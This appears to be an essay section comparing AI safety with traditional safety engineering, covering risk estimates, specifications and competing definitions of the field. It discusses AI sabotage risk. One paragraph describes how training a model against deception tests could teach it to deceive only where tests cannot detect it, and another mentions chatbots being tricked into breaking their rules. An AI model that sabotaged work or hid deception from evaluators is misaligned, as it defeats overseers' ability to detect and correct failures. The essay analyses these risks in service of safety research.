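Companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind about real models. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. The evaluator METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. An outside review is a step towards certification, but Anthropic was already selling the model, and METR had no power to keep it off the market.

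In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer compared AI companies with well-run refineries. According to the engineer, the highest risk that managers at such a refinery routinely accept from any one source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. They also state the "residual risk" that remains after all precautions. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published such an estimate for its own work.

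The engineer then tried the sum for human extinction, starting from 5%, the lower of two median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere was higher than three in a million. The engineer guessed that an international ban on superintelligence might cut the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and a huge investment in alignment research by another ten. At best that gives

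0.05 ÷ 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

which is still about 17 times Compton's limit. But 5% is an opinion about the whole future of a technology, and a refinery's figure is for one year and comes from records of how equipment fails. The sum therefore shows how far apart two attitudes to risk are, more than it measures the risk.

The same article makes better use of a distinction between evident and hidden failures. A flat tyre is evident as soon as the car moves, but a flat spare may stay hidden until the driver needs it. Developers sometimes test a model by giving it a chance to deceive them. If it does, the failure is evident and they can study it. If they then train the model to pass that test, they may teach it to deceive only where the test cannot detect it. That would turn an evident failure into a hidden one, a danger that a reliability engineer can recognise without a theory of superintelligence.

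Other critics thought that the AI field had ignored Nancy Leveson's work in particular. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons from it and argues that no choice of model or algorithm can make an AI system safe without an analysis of the people and institutions around it. *Safety Engineering*, a chapter in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, places AI safety within the wider field of safety engineering and cites Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. Leveson took part in the York debate, but these writers drew on her published work, so they show her influence rather than the debate's.

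### Chambers and the old York hands

In June 2023 Les Chambers, who had spent ten years working on the computer control of chemical reactors, told subscribers to the mailing list that had succeeded York's that neural networks were removing the profession's usual barriers against dangerous failure. He said safety functions, verification and code reviews were all "gone".

Chambers suggested two systems. The first was an abort AI that would recognise evil and deal with it. The idea came from his work in the 1970s, when a separate safety team wrote an "abort" program that recognised dangerous states of the reactor and shut it down, whatever the control software was doing. The second was a "moral AI", built from examples of virtue, that would test other systems. The reactor's program worked because engineers already knew which states were dangerous. Chambers thought that philosophers had defined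 virtue and evil equally well 2,000 years ago, but that claim is much harder to accept.

Bertrand Ricque, a standards expert at the French aerospace company Safran, saw nobody in industry trying to perform a safety function with AI that kept learning while in service. The best error rate he knew of in the car industry was about 3.3 in 1,000 on test data. He proposed waiting to discuss whether such systems were acceptable until the rate had fallen at least 330-fold, to between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million.

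Chambers (2023), in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, called this "discuss later" attitude "foolish in the extreme". He predicted that AI would make the existing regulators redundant and that bodies such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety would replace them. Futurist writing clearly influenced Chambers, a safety engineer, who recommended Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* shortly before Tegmark published his proposal for provably safe systems.

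Two men who had taken part in the York debate 23 years earlier answered Chambers the same day. Thomas (2023) wrote that people who create risks should have to control them and provide evidence that they have done so, and added, "AI doesn't change that." Ladkin (2023) saw no reason to give up ordinary hazard analysis, which he said clearly ruled out machine-learning systems because nobody could calculate their reliability. He asked whether any of the bodies Chambers had named had ever published a reliability assessment of a control system that used machine learning. He said that plenty of such reports existed, but they came from elsewhere.

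Ladkin used "AI safety" to mean the informal standards that machine learning developers applied to their own work, which he did not think would satisfy a proper assessment. This criticism was fair for road vehicles but less fair to institutes that had mostly focused on other machines. Ladkin himself pointed out that chatbots and control systems are almost completely different technologies.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, proposed to the list that if an AI takes over a person's job and causes harm that a reasonable person would have avoided, the law should treat the manufacturer as negligent. This proposal did not depend on settling the disagreement. Courts have spent decades working out what a reasonable person would do, so nobody would have to write a new specification. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to be careful, but it applies only after harm has occurred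 and could not be enforced if a catastrophe had destroyed the courts.

The international standards bodies issued guidance on AI in safety functions in 2024. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) critically examined how the guidance described such systems and still considered it an open question how anyone could verify them for safety-critical use.

### Achiam, Byrnes and the missing specification

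Joshua Achiam made much the same criticism as the engineers, but from inside an AI company, OpenAI. His complaint was that people worried about AI risk had rejected other fields' safety practices. In 2022 he said the practice he most wanted was writing a specification. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, how the AI should behave and how much error was acceptable.

The physicist Steven Byrnes answered him in February 2026. He argued that nobody can specify an AGI's actions in advance, and complained in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that since 2022 some people worried about extinction had begun writing such specifications and were wasting their time. He still wanted the rest of the engineers' rigour, and blamed OpenAI and its competitors more than their critics for its absence.

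His readers found several weak points. One observed that much of the safety work on current chatbots follows the approach Achiam described, in which a specification grows as the models become more capable. People who have seen this approach work may not accept that it will stop working for AGI. Another reader wanted engineers to aim for high reliability on small tasks first, such as a 99.99% success rate at resisting a certain kind of attack.

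Byrnes replied that reliability in one setting does not guarantee it in another. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. He was willing to believe that language models could become that reliable at a specific job, but after years of work nobody had made one that users could not trick into breaking its rules. Even at 99.99% reliability, a service that faced ten million such attacks a day would fail against a thousand of them. A reader who had worked on large cloud systems warned that each improvement beyond about 99.9% requires far more money than the last, and far greater sacrifices in features and speed of development.

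Another reader suggested Leveson's methods, in which the engineer specifies the outcomes to prevent and then the system states in which they could happen. If lightning must not strike a machine, for example, the design has to rule out the state "outdoors in a thunderstorm". The engineer does not have to describe everything the machine should do. This answers Byrnes better than Achiam's hundreds of pages, because the list of intolerable outcomes can be short even when the list of useful actions is endless. His difficulty partly remains, because somebody would still have to recognise the dangerous states of a machine that may invent new technologies before the machine reached one.

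Byrnes thought that a usable specification would probably have to describe an AGI's motives instead of its actions, and admitted that he did not know how to write or test one. Under Soares's division, that is a problem in alignment theory. Byrnes and Achiam agree that AGI needs an engineer's rigour, but they disagree about whether anyone yet knows enough to start by writing a specification, as engineers normally do.

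### Whether AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have asked which meaning of "AI safety" people should adopt. They think the answer matters because it affects who gets research money and whom governments consult.

"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" compares three definitions of the field. The "Safety Conception", which the paper favours, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits the field mainly to disasters that future systems might cause, and is close to what the futurists had in mind. The "Engineering Conception" counts work as AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

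Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains what the field's main projects have in common and whether it would help reduce harm. They argue that the Engineering Conception fails both tests. It leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reason to seek power, and proposals to license the training of large models, although both aim to prevent harm. A company could also follow the engineers' methods while ignoring dangers those methods do not cover. Their main example is harm from autonomous agents, "for which no analogue exists in traditional safety engineering".

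They reject the Catastrophic Conception for similar reasons, and they want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A language model may produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Researchers who study only one of these problems may therefore miss a remedy for the other.

The philosophers' case against the Engineering Conception depends on a rather narrow picture of engineering. Leveson's method covers managers and regulators as well as machines, so it could also cover a licensing scheme. Press operators who tape down a guard switch and bank clerks who steal at least partly resemble an agent that works against its safeguards. The philosophers' argument is stronger on the study of power-seeking, because no hazard analysis can determine what a superintelligence would want.

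They also cite Yampolskiy and Fox among the writers who link AI safety to safety engineering, although the Engineering Conception would exclude most of the research those two called for.

The broad definition has a drawback that the philosophers do not discuss. Besides their methods, safety engineers share a standard for when the evidence is good enough, and some of them have a duty to refuse work that falls short. A field that includes every project aimed at reducing harm has no such shared standard. A philosopher's argument about power-seeking, a survey of biased hiring software and a proof about an operating system can all belong to it, and an official deciding whether to allow a particular model into use would still need someone to say how much weight to give each.
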